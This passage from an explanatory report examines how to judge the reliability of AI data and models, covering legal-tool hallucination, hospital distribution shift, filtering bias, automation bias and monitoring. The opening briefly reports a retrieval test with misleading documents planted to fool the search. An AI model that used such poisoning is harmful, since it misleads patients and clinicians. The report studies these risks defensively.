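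In a test with 120 health documents, the method retrieved less of the misleading material planted to fool the search than a search by similarity alone did, and its results were more precise. The collection was very small, and the test measured which documents the system found, not whether patients or doctors would get better answers. An optional step adjusts a document's reliability rating to match that of documents with similar content. This could raise the rating of a good page from an unknown source, but it might also raise the rating of a false page that closely imitates an official leaflet.

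### Grades for medical evidence

Medicine already has a widely used way of grading evidence. *Med-R³* (2025), a method for training medical models to find and use evidence, has a language model sort documents into six levels:

1. Meta-analyses and systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies
2. Randomised controlled trials
3. Cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time
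4. Case-control studies, which compare people who have a condition with people who don't
5. Reports on individual cases
6. Background information or expert opinion

Expert opinion is at the bottom of the medical evidence scale, although expert review is near the top of most data quality tiers. The medical scale grades the evidence for a claim, while the data quality tiers grade how a record was checked. A pharmacist who confirms that a record matches a large trial is doing expert review, but one who gives an opinion without citing a study is offering only expert opinion.

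The model in *Med-R³* assigns each document an evidence level based on its structure and characteristics. A badly run randomised trial would still be classed as a randomised trial, so the level doesn't show whether its conclusion is correct. The first warning of a rare side effect is likely to come from a case report, which a system that accepts only the top levels would miss. For questions about safety, it may be better to rank documents by evidence level than to exclude the lower levels.

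There is some evidence that such grades improve answers. *META-RAG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) ranked and filtered medical articles from the research database PubMed, using principles inspired by meta-analysis, and improved accuracy by up to 11.4%. That is its best result on benchmark questions, not an average. Unlike the test with 120 documents, though, the figure measures the answers and not just the search.

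### Legal research tools

Law is a good test of whether vetted sources are enough, because legal databases contain real statutes and judgments. Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested commercial research tools that search these databases and answer with a language model. The makers included LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, according to *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026). Some companies had advertised their tools as free of hallucinations, but *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the tools tested hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. The researchers had fixed their method in advance, so they couldn't choose the analysis that looked worst for the companies.

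Retrieval did reduce errors. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) puts the legal tools' error rate at 17–34%, compared with 43% for GPT-4, so the tools made about a fifth to three-fifths fewer errors. *Commit or Abstain?* also cites a rate of at least 58% for general-purpose models, but that figure comes from another study, so retrieval shouldn't be credited with the whole difference. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and these results are for an early generation of legal tools, which may differ from what the companies sell now.

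An answer can be false even when every document it relies on is real. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that invented cases are only the simplest failure. A model can also cite a real judgment from the wrong jurisdiction, rely on one that no longer applies, or claim that a judgment supports something it doesn't. Checking only that the case exists will miss all of these errors.

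Some simple arithmetic shows how little better vetting may achieve. Suppose a system finds the right document for 90% of questions, 99% of its documents are correct, and the model reads the right document correctly 92% of the time. If the answer is right only when all three steps work, and failures at each step are independent, its accuracy is

0.90 × 0.99 × 0.92 = 82%

Correcting every remaining error in the documents would raise the share of correct answers to only 83%, while finding the right document for 98% of questions would raise it to 89%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a project with well-vetted sources might gain more from improving its search. A project whose documents were only 70% correct might gain more from correcting them.

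Newer research suggests that good sources help models, but only to a degree. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) checked the laws and court precedents that models cited in written answers. OpenAI's o3 model hallucinated 34.7% of its references without example answers in the prompt and 30.8% with them. Every model in the study did better when the prompt included legal text as well as examples. The hallucination rate was 66.9% for precedents and 14.8% for laws, so a system that supplied only the text of laws would not address the larger problem of hallucinated precedents.

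*Commit or Abstain?* cites a comparison of eight generations of general-purpose ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated case citations did not consistently fall. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. This is weak evidence about the newest legal tools, which add retrieval to a model. But *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) cites recent benchmarks in which legal AI systems still invented citations or contradicted the text they had retrieved.

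Such errors continue to reach the courts. In October 2026 a US federal court examined filings whose author admitted taking legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. *Commit or Abstain?* also cites a public tracker that had counted 2,203 such cases, 1,264 of them from 2026. More people now use these tools and judges have learned to look for false citations, so the count doesn't show that the tools are getting worse.

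## Do higher tiers help when the inputs differ from the training data?

Correct labels make a model more reliable on the kinds of case they cover, but do much less for kinds that are rare or missing. Suppose a model that reads scans is right about 97% of common conditions and 60% of rare ones, and rare conditions make up 2% of its certification test. Its error rate on the test is

0.98 × 3% + 0.02 × 40% = 3.7%

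A specialist hospital then installs the model. Rare conditions make up 20% of its cases, so the error rate is

0.80 × 3% + 0.20 × 40% = 10.4%

The model now makes nearly three times as many mistakes, although it hasn't changed and no label was wrong.

More label checking would not help much. If checking raised accuracy on common conditions from 97% to 98%, the hospital's error rate would fall only to 9.6%. If the developer instead collected enough rare cases to raise accuracy on them from 60% to 80%, the error rate would fall to 6.4%.

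The hospital could have predicted the 10.4% error rate if it had known the model's accuracy on rare conditions. But a certification test with 500 scans would include only ten that show rare conditions. If the model got six of those ten right, its true accuracy on them could plausibly be from 26% to 88%, which would put the hospital's error rate between about 5% and 17%. Measuring that accuracy to within five percentage points would take about 370 scans of rare conditions.

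### Mix, meaning and new kinds of case

In this example, the hospital saw the same kinds of case as the test contained, but in different proportions. This is the easiest change to deal with, because anyone who has a separate result for each kind can recalculate the average using the hospital's proportions.

The meaning of a label can also change. One hospital might record pneumonia as soon as a doctor suspects it, and another only after an X-ray confirms it. A model trained at the first hospital would do worse at the second even if the patients were identical. Recalculating the average can't fix this, so someone has to relabel some of the cases using the second hospital's definition.

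A model may be given a new kind of case, such as a child's X-ray when all the training images show adults. The test results can't predict its error rate on such cases because the test contained none.

A move to a new hospital can bring all three changes at once, which makes a drop in accuracy hard to explain.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which a patient's organs begin to fail. Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, developed a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

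Wong and colleagues mainly measured the AUC, the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. They found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

A change in the label's meaning explains at least part of the gap. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition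 wasn't the clinically meaningful one.

A high accuracy grade for Epic's labels would have been almost no evidence that the model could warn doctors about sepsis they had not yet noticed. An auditor could have given that grade by confirming that every label matched the patient's bill.

### WILDS

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets in which the training and test data differ in ways that occur in real use. The table shows four of them.

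| Task | What changed | Accuracy without the change | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | The slides came from a new hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Finding heads of wheat in photos | The fields were on another continent | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Recognising toxic comments | The score is for the worst demographic group, not the average | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Completing computer code | The code came from new projects | 75.4% | 67.9% |

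A drop like this can also happen because the new cases are harder for any model. To check this for wheat, Koh and colleagues trained another model partly on photos from the new locations and tested it on the same kind of photos. It scored 63.3%, so the photos weren't too hard for a model that had seen similar ones. The tumour figures have no such control. The two scores come from different hospitals' slides, so harder slides may explain part of the 23-point gap. The score at the new hospital also varied a lot between training runs.

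*WILDS* can't show how often a change of setting lowers accuracy, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets where the drop was large. They left out several others, including one of driving scenes from different locations, because accuracy on them hardly fell.

They also tried three training methods meant to make models more robust. On the tumour slides, all three did worse than ordinary training. The main success was with toxic comments, where a method that concentrates on the group with the most errors raised accuracy for the worst group from 56% to 70%. That group was rare in the training data, but the method could give its examples more weight. No training method can do this for a hospital that supplied no examples.

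### Newer tests in hospitals

Today's medical models are often trained on far more data than those in *WILDS*, but moving them to a new hospital still causes problems. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten pathology foundation models, which are general models that developers train on large collections of tissue slides and then adapt to particular tasks. The researchers could predict a slide's medical centre from a model's internal description of the slide more accurately than they could predict the type of cancer it showed.

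Centres leave such traces partly because they stain tissue differently. The traces led the models to make mistakes, and they tended to confuse a slide with slides of other cancers from the same centre. A model would still learn to rely on the stain even if every slide were labelled perfectly.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a later study by Kömen and colleagues, who found that none of 20 such models was fully robust. Standardising the colours of the slides and adjusting the models' internal descriptions did not remove the drop in accuracy between centres. Models with more training data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.69), though they probably differed in other ways too.

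*Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock* (Tan, Froese and colleagues, 2026) tested a 2019 model on intensive-care patients in Boston and Amsterdam. The model predicts septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis. The table gives the AUC for each combination.

| Where the training data came from | Tested in Boston | Tested in Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| The same city | 0.83 | 0.89 |
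| Both cities | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| The other city | 0.60 | 0.77 |

The model trained on Amsterdam data did only a little better than guessing when tested on Boston data. One likely reason is that the hospitals record different things. A common kidney test was missing from 86.5% of the Amsterdam data but only 0.5% of the Boston data, and Amsterdam gives patients' ages in ranges to protect their privacy. A reviewer who checked the Amsterdam records would have found nothing to correct in the missing tests or the age ranges.

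Epic has also replaced its sepsis model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems. Each system had first adjusted the model using data from its own past patients.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
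| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which alerts catch 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. The old version's AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But if Michigan had used Emory's alert threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and perhaps far fewer. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at predicting sepsis that begins before a patient reaches hospital, so differences in the mix of cases would explain some of the variation between sites.

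The results also depend on what counts as one prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 for the new version when each hospital stay counts as one prediction, but 0.62 when each score counts separately. When scores were counted separately, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one.

Some models do perform well at new sites. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, took a model that Duke Health had developed and tested it in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. Its AUC was above 0.9 at all four sites. If Wong and colleagues are right about which cases are easier, an emergency department is a favourable place to test a sepsis model, so this result may not hold on the wards.

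### Mixing data sources

An obvious response is to train on data from many sources. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues tested this in *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) with CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. They trained it on data from six sources, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-photo site Shutterstock and LAION's web images. Most training sets had no more than 15 million image-caption pairs. They compared each model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photos, with its accuracy on unusual versions such as sketches, sculptures and objects against odd backgrounds.

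No source produced the most robust model on every test. Shutterstock worked best for sketches and Reddit for odd backgrounds. Wikipedia, one of the more carefully curated sources, did not consistently beat sources with little filtering. This is a reason for caution about quality tiers, although the study compared different sources rather than more and less thoroughly checked versions of the same source.

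On a given test, a model trained on equal parts of Flickr and LAION was more robust than one trained on the worse source and less robust than one trained on the better source. The same happened when Nguyen and colleagues doubled the data by using everything from both, so mixing did not combine the strengths of the sources. Averaging the outputs of two separately trained models gave nearly the same robustness as training one model on the mixture, so a developer can estimate the effect of adding a source without another full training run.

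Tan and colleagues' results, published four years later in a very different field, show the same pattern. Training on both cities gave an AUC between those from training on the test city alone and on the other city alone. They conclude that pooling data helps a model generalise, which is true compared with using only the other city's data. But in Boston, a model trained only on Boston's data would have done better. Nobody tested the pooled model in a third city, where it would matter most.

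A developer who knows where people will use a model should therefore look for data from there. One who doesn't know can mix data sources as a hedge, which avoids the worst outcome but misses the best one.

### What strict filtering removes

A filter can make coverage worse without anyone noticing. Suppose 2% of a text collection is in a dialect, and a filter keeps 20% of the standard text but only 10% of the dialect text. The filtered collection looks cleaner, but the dialect's share of the training data has fallen to about 1%.

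*Data Caricatures* (2025) found that real filters behave this way towards African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar. The researchers ran 16 automatic filters, which screen text for language, toxicity or quality, on equal numbers of web pages in this variety and in what they call White Mainstream English. Thirteen were more likely to remove the pages in African American Language. The researchers also studied C4, a large collection of English web text filtered with a list of banned words. The filtering made every grammatical feature of the variety rarer, and some much rarer than others, so the remaining text also gave a distorted picture of its grammar.

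Some evidence, including from the same study, points the other way. The banned-word list removed many texts that annotators judged inappropriate or stereotyped. The annotators also thought 51% of the C4 texts with features of the variety were probably not by native speakers. Most of these did not look like human writing to them, and the rest included corporate posts that imitated the dialect. Restoring all the removed texts would therefore give a model many caricatures along with real speech. However, the annotators agreed on which texts were stereotyped no more often than chance, so that part of the evidence is weak.

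Eleven of the 16 filters also favored transcripts of real conversations over lyrics and tweets. Because such transcripts are scarce online, the researchers suggested that the choice of sources may matter more than the filter, which can only select from text that has already been collected.

Filtering can also improve robustness. Nguyen and colleagues cite LAION, whose creators used an existing CLIP model to discard web images with badly matching captions. Models trained on the filtered data performed better on some kinds of unusual images. Whether a filter helps or harms depends on whether it removes noise or legitimate variety, and a single average score doesn't show which it removed.

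*Data Caricatures* measured what the filters removed, not how models trained on the filtered data treat people. A medical chatbot trained on less text in a dialect will probably misunderstand speakers of that dialect more often, but this study doesn't show that.

Unusual patients face a similar risk. A rule that deletes implausible measurements may delete those of the sickest people, whose blood pressure or temperature really is extreme. Tan and colleagues had clinicians review their limits to keep values that were extreme but possible. A project could also report what share of each group's data remains after every filter. This takes little work and would have exposed the loss in the dialect example, but it only works for groups that the project counts.

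### Testing at new sites

The most direct way to find out whether a model works elsewhere is to keep all the data from some sites out of training and test on those. Splitting the records at random is not enough, because tissue slides from one hospital then end up in both halves, and the model can score better by recognising that hospital's stain. The developer also needs a separate site for choosing the model's settings, or those settings will gradually be fitted to the test sites. For *WILDS*, Koh and colleagues used one set of wildlife cameras for training, another for choosing settings and a third for the final test.

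This comes close to the strongest of Kim's four levels of evidence, but a few sites can't prove much. A model that passes at four randomly chosen hospitals could still fail at up to 53% of hospitals (1 − 0.05^¼), by the same arithmetic as for an audit that finds no errors. To get that bound below 10%, it would have to pass at 29 hospitals in a row. Hospitals that volunteer for such studies are also rarely a random sample, since many are university hospitals with good records.

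Each hospital can instead test the model on its own patients, as Wong and colleagues recommend. A large hospital can collect enough cases fairly quickly. Michigan, for example, recorded 1,345 cases of sepsis in four months. For a small hospital with 50 cases, the estimated share of cases the model catches would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, which is too imprecise for choosing a safe alert score.

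Another difficulty is that a model already in use can affect the data used to test it. An alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a blood culture, and the study's definition of sepsis relied on those orders, so the alerts could make the model appear more accurate than it was. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, which suggests that the effect was small.

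Hospitals should also test performance separately for important patient groups. Wong and colleagues compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that differences in performance mostly followed how common sepsis was in each group. But these tests can find problems only in groups that the hospital records and that are large enough.

People also have to act on test results. In August 2025, four years after the poor results from Michigan, more than 100 organisations were still using Epic's original model.

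### Stating the conditions of use

A developer can limit a certificate to the conditions under which the evidence holds, such as "adults only" or "slides from this scanner". Epic advises hospitals to disregard the new sepsis model's scores during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because scores that early are unreliable without one. Hospitals can act on this restriction by doing the blood test sooner.

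But the restriction also removes hard cases from the evaluation. At Michigan, 30.1% of sepsis patients met the definition within the first hour and before a blood count, so Wong and colleagues left them out. The alert score that caught 60% of the remaining cases therefore caught only about 42% of all sepsis cases (0.60 × 0.699). At Emory, where the restriction excluded 9.8%, the figure was about 54%. A doctor who reads "60%" without knowing about the exclusion will trust the model too much.

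Conditions can also cover only the differences somebody has thought of. A developer can easily exclude children, but before the pathology studies few would have thought to specify the stain. A hospital may also break a condition without realising it, for example when it buys a new scanner.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Software can also look for inputs unlike the training data and pass them to a person. A simple method converts each input into a list of numbers, measures its distance from the nearest training examples and declines to answer if the distance is above a cut-off. In a related approach called "cautious classification", the model may abstain from making a prediction. Campagner and colleagues (2025) use it to help medical models cope with changes in their data.

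In the example of the specialist hospital, suppose a detector flags 70% of the rare conditions and 5% of the common ones. Of 1,000 scans, it sends 140 rare and 40 common ones to a doctor. The model reads the other 820 and gets about 47 wrong, so its error rate falls from 10.4% to 5.7%. In return, doctors have to read 18% of the scans themselves, and most patients with rare conditions get no benefit from the model. (The detection rates are invented.)

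A model can read some unfamiliar slides correctly. Because pathology models pick up so much about where a slide came from, a detector could probably recognise slides from a new hospital easily. But it might then flag every slide from that hospital, including those the model would read correctly, and staff would soon raise the cut-off or turn the detector off. Failing to flag a slide that the model misreads is more dangerous. This may happen when a rare tumour looks so much like a common one that the detector misses it and the model gives a confident wrong answer.

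A detector that examines one input at a time also can't identify a change in the mix of cases, since each case may look familiar. To find such a change, a hospital has to compare its proportions of each type of case with those in the training data, which is one reason to keep monitoring a model after release. If a label's meaning has changed, even the proportions may look normal. The hospital will discover this only if its doctors label a sample of cases and compare their labels with the model's.

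## What checks remain between a certified model and a consequential decision?

A certified model still gives some wrong answers, and its certificate can't show which. An organisation using the model therefore needs ways to check individual answers before anyone acts on them and to notice if the answers get worse.

### Four ways to grade an answer

Suppose a system shows a patient the maximum daily dose of a painkiller and cites a leaflet. The easiest check is to compare the answer with the source automatically. A script can confirm that the leaflet exists and contains the quoted sentence, and that the number and unit match. The script will still pass an adult dose in an answer about a child unless someone has written a rule about age, and it can't check whether the leaflet is correct.

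A second model can check things that are hard to turn into a rule, such as whether the leaflet supports the answer, but it may miss the same errors as the first. Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations, most of them working on cars and other safety-critical systems. One engineer uses a model to find badly labelled driving data, because scripts miss a misplaced lane marking and people can't look at every recording. As in confident learning, though, the model misses errors that it learned from its own training labels.

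Human review depends heavily on what the reviewer sees. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three ways of helping people check AI answers against a document. Some people had only the full document, some also got passages picked out by a search program, and others got an explanation written by a language model. The passages and the explanations both saved time, but the explanations made people rely more on the answers and notice fewer of the wrong ones. This makes sense, because an explanation gives readers a case for the answer instead of leaving them to judge the evidence themselves. For complicated questions, having people read the full document may still give the most accurate results.

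With signed approval, a named person also takes responsibility for releasing the answer. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, describe a British economics course in which a tutor checked AI-generated podcasts, FAQs and study guides against the lecture slides and other sources. The tutor regenerated vague or unsuitable sections, and students received the results labelled "AI-generated and academically verified". Producing and checking a week's material took about half an hour. The signature gives people someone to ask when they find a mistake, but it doesn't show how carefully the signer checked the material.

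A quality grade applies only to one answer in one situation. If a pharmacist approves a dose for a healthy adult and the system reuses the same text for someone with kidney failure, the approval no longer applies.

### Selective answering

People can't review every answer if a system gives thousands a day. In *selective answering*, the system gives each answer a confidence score, releases answers that score above a threshold, and sends the other questions to a person.

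Suppose a medicines service gets 1,000 questions a day, and the model's answers fall into four groups. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| Model's confidence | Answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 5 |
| 95% | 240 | 12 |
| 80% | 160 | 32 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 |

Pharmacists answer the questions that the system holds back, and they get 5% of them wrong. The service can then choose between these thresholds:

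| Lowest confidence released | Answered automatically | Error rate of automatic answers | Sent to pharmacists | Wrong answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 1,000 | 9.9% | 0 | 99 |
| 80% | 900 | 5.4% | 100 | 54 |
| 95% | 740 | 2.3% | 260 | 30 |
| 99% | 500 | 1.0% | 500 | 30 |

Each rise in the threshold makes the automatic answers more accurate. But going from 95% to 99% nearly doubles the pharmacists' work without reducing the total number of mistakes, because they get as many of those 240 questions wrong as the model would. A service that looked only at the error rate of its automatic answers would choose 99% and gain nothing from the extra work. Sending a question to a person makes sense only if that person is more likely to get it right, or if the model's mistakes on such questions would be more harmful.

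All this depends on the model's confidence being *calibrated*, which means about 95% of the answers given with 95% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. The model above is calibrated. If its confidence were instead 99% for each of the first three groups, a 99% threshold would release 900 answers, and 5.4% of them would be wrong instead of the expected 1%.

A common summary of calibration can hide this. The expected calibration error takes the gap between confidence and accuracy at each level and weights it by the share of answers at that level:

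0.9 × (0.99 − 0.946) + 0.1 × (0.50 − 0.50) = 0.04

A gap of four percentage points means the service releases more than five times as many wrong answers per thousand as it expects. It would do better to check a random sample of the answers above its threshold and count the mistakes.

Overconfidence is easy to correct if the model still gives its better answers a higher confidence. The service can measure the accuracy at each confidence level and use that figure instead of the stated one. This wouldn't help in the last example, because three groups with very different error rates now share the same stated confidence.

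The correction also holds only for questions like those in the sample. *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reviews 27 studies of AI in vehicles, factories and other physical systems. Several showed that models can remain confident on unfamiliar data, so a confidence threshold doesn't replace a detector for unfamiliar inputs.

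### Do professionals catch wrong advice?

The example assumed that pharmacists are wrong 5% of the time whatever the model suggests. In practice, reviewers often see the model's answer first, and it influences theirs. The tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily is called *automation bias*.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions. Around 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

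Doctors who had the flawed suggestions scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points, with an uncertainty range of 8.3 to 19.7. Because half of the cases contained errors, the drop in scores on those cases was probably about twice as large.

Automation bias explains only part of that loss. The comparison group had error-free suggestions, so even a doctor who spotted and ignored every planted error would have had less help than doctors in that group. The trial also can't show whether the doctors would have done better without AI.

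Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided this problem by having doctors answer each question alone before they saw any advice. The 46 doctors, all working in dermatology, each answered 16 exam-style questions. They then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA, with the sources it cited, and could revise their own answers.

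With CORA's advice, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time, but they gave up a right answer 35.4% of the time when CORA contradicted it with a wrong one.

Counts from Chanda and colleagues imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The doctors would have scored about five points higher by accepting all of its answers. It is still worth keeping the doctors, because exam questions leave out the patient and somebody has to notice when the system fails on a new kind of case. But human review doesn't automatically improve the final answers, so a project should measure whether its own review does so.

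In other studies, the effect of incorrect AI advice ranges from small to very large. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreting X-rays became 13.4 percentage points more accurate after correct AI feedback and 4.8 points less accurate after incorrect feedback (9.6 points less for students). In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although on average they trusted these less than the correct ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who mostly relied on their own judgement.

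The smallest effect comes from *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without an AI model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 of those 120 (10%), the pathologist adopted the wrong prediction in a way that met the researchers' strict definition of harm.

Expertise seems to explain part of this range, but it doesn't fully protect against wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was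 wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

A general distrust of AI doesn't solve the problem either, because a reviewer has to distrust the right answers. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, which reviews earlier research, found that experienced clinicians tended to trust AI less, but that clinicians often couldn't reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Confidence is a poor guide too. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, but their confidence did not match the AI's accuracy. (Some of that gap may simply mean that the AI failed on harder cases.)

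Many of these experiments included far more errors than a decent system would make. That could exaggerate the harm per patient and make reviewers look more alert than they would be when the advice is nearly always right. The lung pathology trial is somewhat reassuring, because only 2.3% of its predictions were wrong and the pathologists still resisted most of the wrong ones.

Grading the advice can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the suggestions contained deliberate errors. The design partly resembled the Pakistani trial's, but every doctor faced the errors and only one group got two warnings. The first gave ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks. The second showed a traffic-light colour and an accuracy rating for the advice on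 each case, based on the average judgement of three models from different families.

The group with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't show which warning worked, because the doctors got both. I expect the traffic light helped more, since a single benchmark score is the same for good and bad suggestions. But other models may spot errors planted by researchers more easily than errors a model makes on its own.

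### Does a "verified" label make people check less?

No published trial seems to have put a "verified" label on AI advice at random and counted how many errors professionals then missed. The closest evidence is about citations and comes from the dermatology study, in which doctors judged whether each cited source supported what CORA said before they gave their final answers. When CORA was wrong and a doctor had initially been right, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

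That is a fall from 92% to 35%, though the numbers are small. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the support at random, so a doctor who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more willing to see support for it in the source. Relying on citations sometimes misled the doctors, but it was reasonable in general, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the doctors saw support and on 65.8% of the others.

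Studies of laypeople give mixed results. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, a survey experiment, patients who read that a regulator had approved an AI device were less likely to say they would seek a second opinion (odds ratio 0.63). If half the patients would otherwise have wanted one, about 39% would after reading about the approval. These are stated intentions, and skipping a second opinion may be sensible if the approval was sound.

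In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an automated adviser. Some read that an agency had certified the adviser, some that a mathematical proof showed it would respect their preferences, and others read neither. These assurances had almost no effect on trust, and hearing that an investment had succeeded or failed changed it far more.

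One of the British students said that after seeing their label, "I relaxed and actually learned". Another said it had made him "more critical, not less" and that he had begun to ask deeper questions. These accounts come from an interviewer's notes on 36 students, and nobody measured how much the students checked.

Relaxing is partly what the label is for, since there is little point in paying a tutor to check something if every student has to check it again. The danger is that the checking gets worse and the label stays. Suppose readers catch half of the errors in unlabelled answers but only 10% in labelled ones. If the verifier catches 70% of the errors, the two together catch 73% (1 − 0.3 × 0.9), which is much better than readers alone. If the verifier becomes overworked and catches only 20%, the two together catch 28%, and people would be safer with no label at all. (These rates are invented.)

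Dang and Nguyen warn of this because generating more material takes almost no effort, while checking it takes time. They recommend recording who checked what, and when. A label such as "pharmacist compared the dose with the current leaflet on 3 October" would also show readers what is left for them to check.

### Watching the system after release

The simplest form of monitoring is to collect reports of failures. These reports are valuable because they concern actual harm, but they include only the errors that people notice and bother to report. They also don't show how many answers were fine, so a rise in reports may just mean that more people are using the system.

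The worst cases can be missing from the data. A specialist in vehicle data told Gopinath and colleagues that severe crashes destroy the equipment meant to record them. A team could study 10,000 crashes and still lack data on the most important 10%, which the specialist said account for 95% of fatal accidents.

Experts can estimate a service's error rate by regularly checking random samples of its answers. Suppose a service normally gets 2% of its answers wrong, and experts check 300 random answers each month. They would expect to find six errors and would raise an alarm if they found 11 or more. With the error rate still at 2%, this would produce a false alarm about once every two years. If the error rate doubled to 4%, there would be about a 65% chance of an alarm in the first month and an 88% chance within two. At 1,000 questions a day, each month of delay would mean about 600 extra wrong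 answers.

Software can monitor the inputs continuously, which is faster. Monitoring during use was the most common of the eight kinds of method in Gopinath and colleagues' review, appearing in 11 of the 27 studies. But a monitor needs something to compare new data with. If a faulty sensor distorted the training data, a monitor that uses those data as its baseline may miss the fault. Gopinath and colleagues therefore recommend independent reference data, among other measures.

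A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. Only one of the 27 studies reported telling an operator that an input was unfamiliar, and none tested how operators understood such warnings or responded to them.

When monitoring shows a problem, the model or dataset should lose its grade, as a demoted variant does in ClinVar. This works best if the project decides beforehand what result triggers the withdrawal, who can order it and what people should use instead. The project also needs a log of which model version and source each answer relied on to find earlier answers that need rechecking.

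Withdrawing a record is harder once a model has learned from it. One of the practitioners gave the example of deleting a person's data point after fitting a line through it. The line doesn't move, and it still predicts that person's value. A project that demotes a wrong dose in its training data has to retrain the model or find another way to block the answer.

A system can also go wrong while the certified model stays the same and its certificate still looks valid. Another practitioner described a coding agent that gave strange responses until someone cleared its stored memory, which had become corrupted.

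It is often unclear who should notice such things. Gopinath and colleagues' interviewees said that teams look after their own sources, models or checks, but nobody is responsible for the whole chain. A defect can then pass through several stages that each look fine to the team in charge. The sample is small and weighted towards the car industry, but the problem would be familiar in a hospital where one company supplies the model, another supplies the drug database, and hospital staff write the instructions. Someone needs the authority to stop the system even if their own part is working.

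### What the rules require

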